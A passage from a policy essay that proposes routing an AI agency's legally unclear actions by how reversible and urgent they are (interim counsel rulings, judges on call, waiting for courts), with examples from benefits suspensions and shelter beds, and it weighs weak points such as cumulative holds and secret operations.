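| Tiered escalation | Good for small or narrow questions, poor for broad ones that need a full court case | Rises with the stakes, unless the agency rates its own stakes too low | Senior lawyers and judges know more law but less about the database |
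| Default to inaction | Worst, except where delay is cheap | Strong if only a court or legislature can lift it, weak if counsel can | Asks little of the interpreter at first, but somebody must know what stopping will do |

All three depend on an AI that notices when the law is unclear.

### A combined design

Each design did best in a different kind of case, which suggests using all three. The combination below is an original proposal, and no government is known to have tried it for AI. For each type of action, the legislature decides in advance whether the agency can undo it and how long it can wait. Those two ratings choose the route:

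| | The action can wait | The action can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can undo it | The ordinary tiers answer, and the AI carries on as before until they do | Agency counsel make an interim ruling, with a cap, an expiry date and automatic review |
| Nobody can undo it | The AI does nothing until a court or legislature has ruled | A judge on call or a named senior official decides that one case |

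Where the law already requires a judge's permission, as with private routers, an interim ruling cannot replace it. Counsel can settle only questions that come up while the AI carries out the judge's order.

Many actions, such as suspending benefits, are only partly reversible, so they fall between the rows. The agency should treat such an action as irreversible once it has gone on long enough to cause lasting harm. A suspension might count as reversible until the next rent payment is due and as irreversible after that. The agency should also split an action where it can, so that the AI sends the letter today and leaves the suspension to the higher lawyers.

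The ratings also have to cover doing nothing. Suppose an AI assigns beds in emergency shelters during a cold spell, and it is unclear whether people without identity papers qualify. Giving someone a bed is easy to undo and refusing one may not be, so the safer temporary answer is to give out the beds. A rule that covered only the AI's actions might lead it to wait instead.

The combined design still handles several kinds of case badly. It does worst with decisions that are urgent and irreversible, such as whether to fire on a target that may not be lawful or shut down a hospital system during an attack. A judge on call may have ten minutes and one side's account of the facts. Approval in advance helps with situations that lawyers have foreseen, but other cases will depend on the judgement of whoever is on duty.

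Small reversible acts can also add up to an irreversible one. An AI might place a two-day hold on a family's payments four times in a month, each time under a different ruling and within its limit. To catch this, the agency would have to count holds by household as well as by legal question, which means linking records that privacy law may require it to keep apart.

Secret work is another weak point, because the cap, the register and the notices to households all depend on somebody outside the agency being able to see what the AI did. In an intelligence operation, the only outsiders who can see this may be a judge and a few legislators with security clearances, who can't compare what they hear with complaints from the public.

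Officials also have a reason to call reversible actions urgent, because urgent ones go to their own lawyers instead of the ordinary tiers. Ratings set by the legislature limit this, but new types of action will appear between sessions, and the agency will have to rate them first. Until the legislature confirms such a rating, the agency should treat the action as one that can wait, although this will sometimes be wrong in a real emergency of a new kind.
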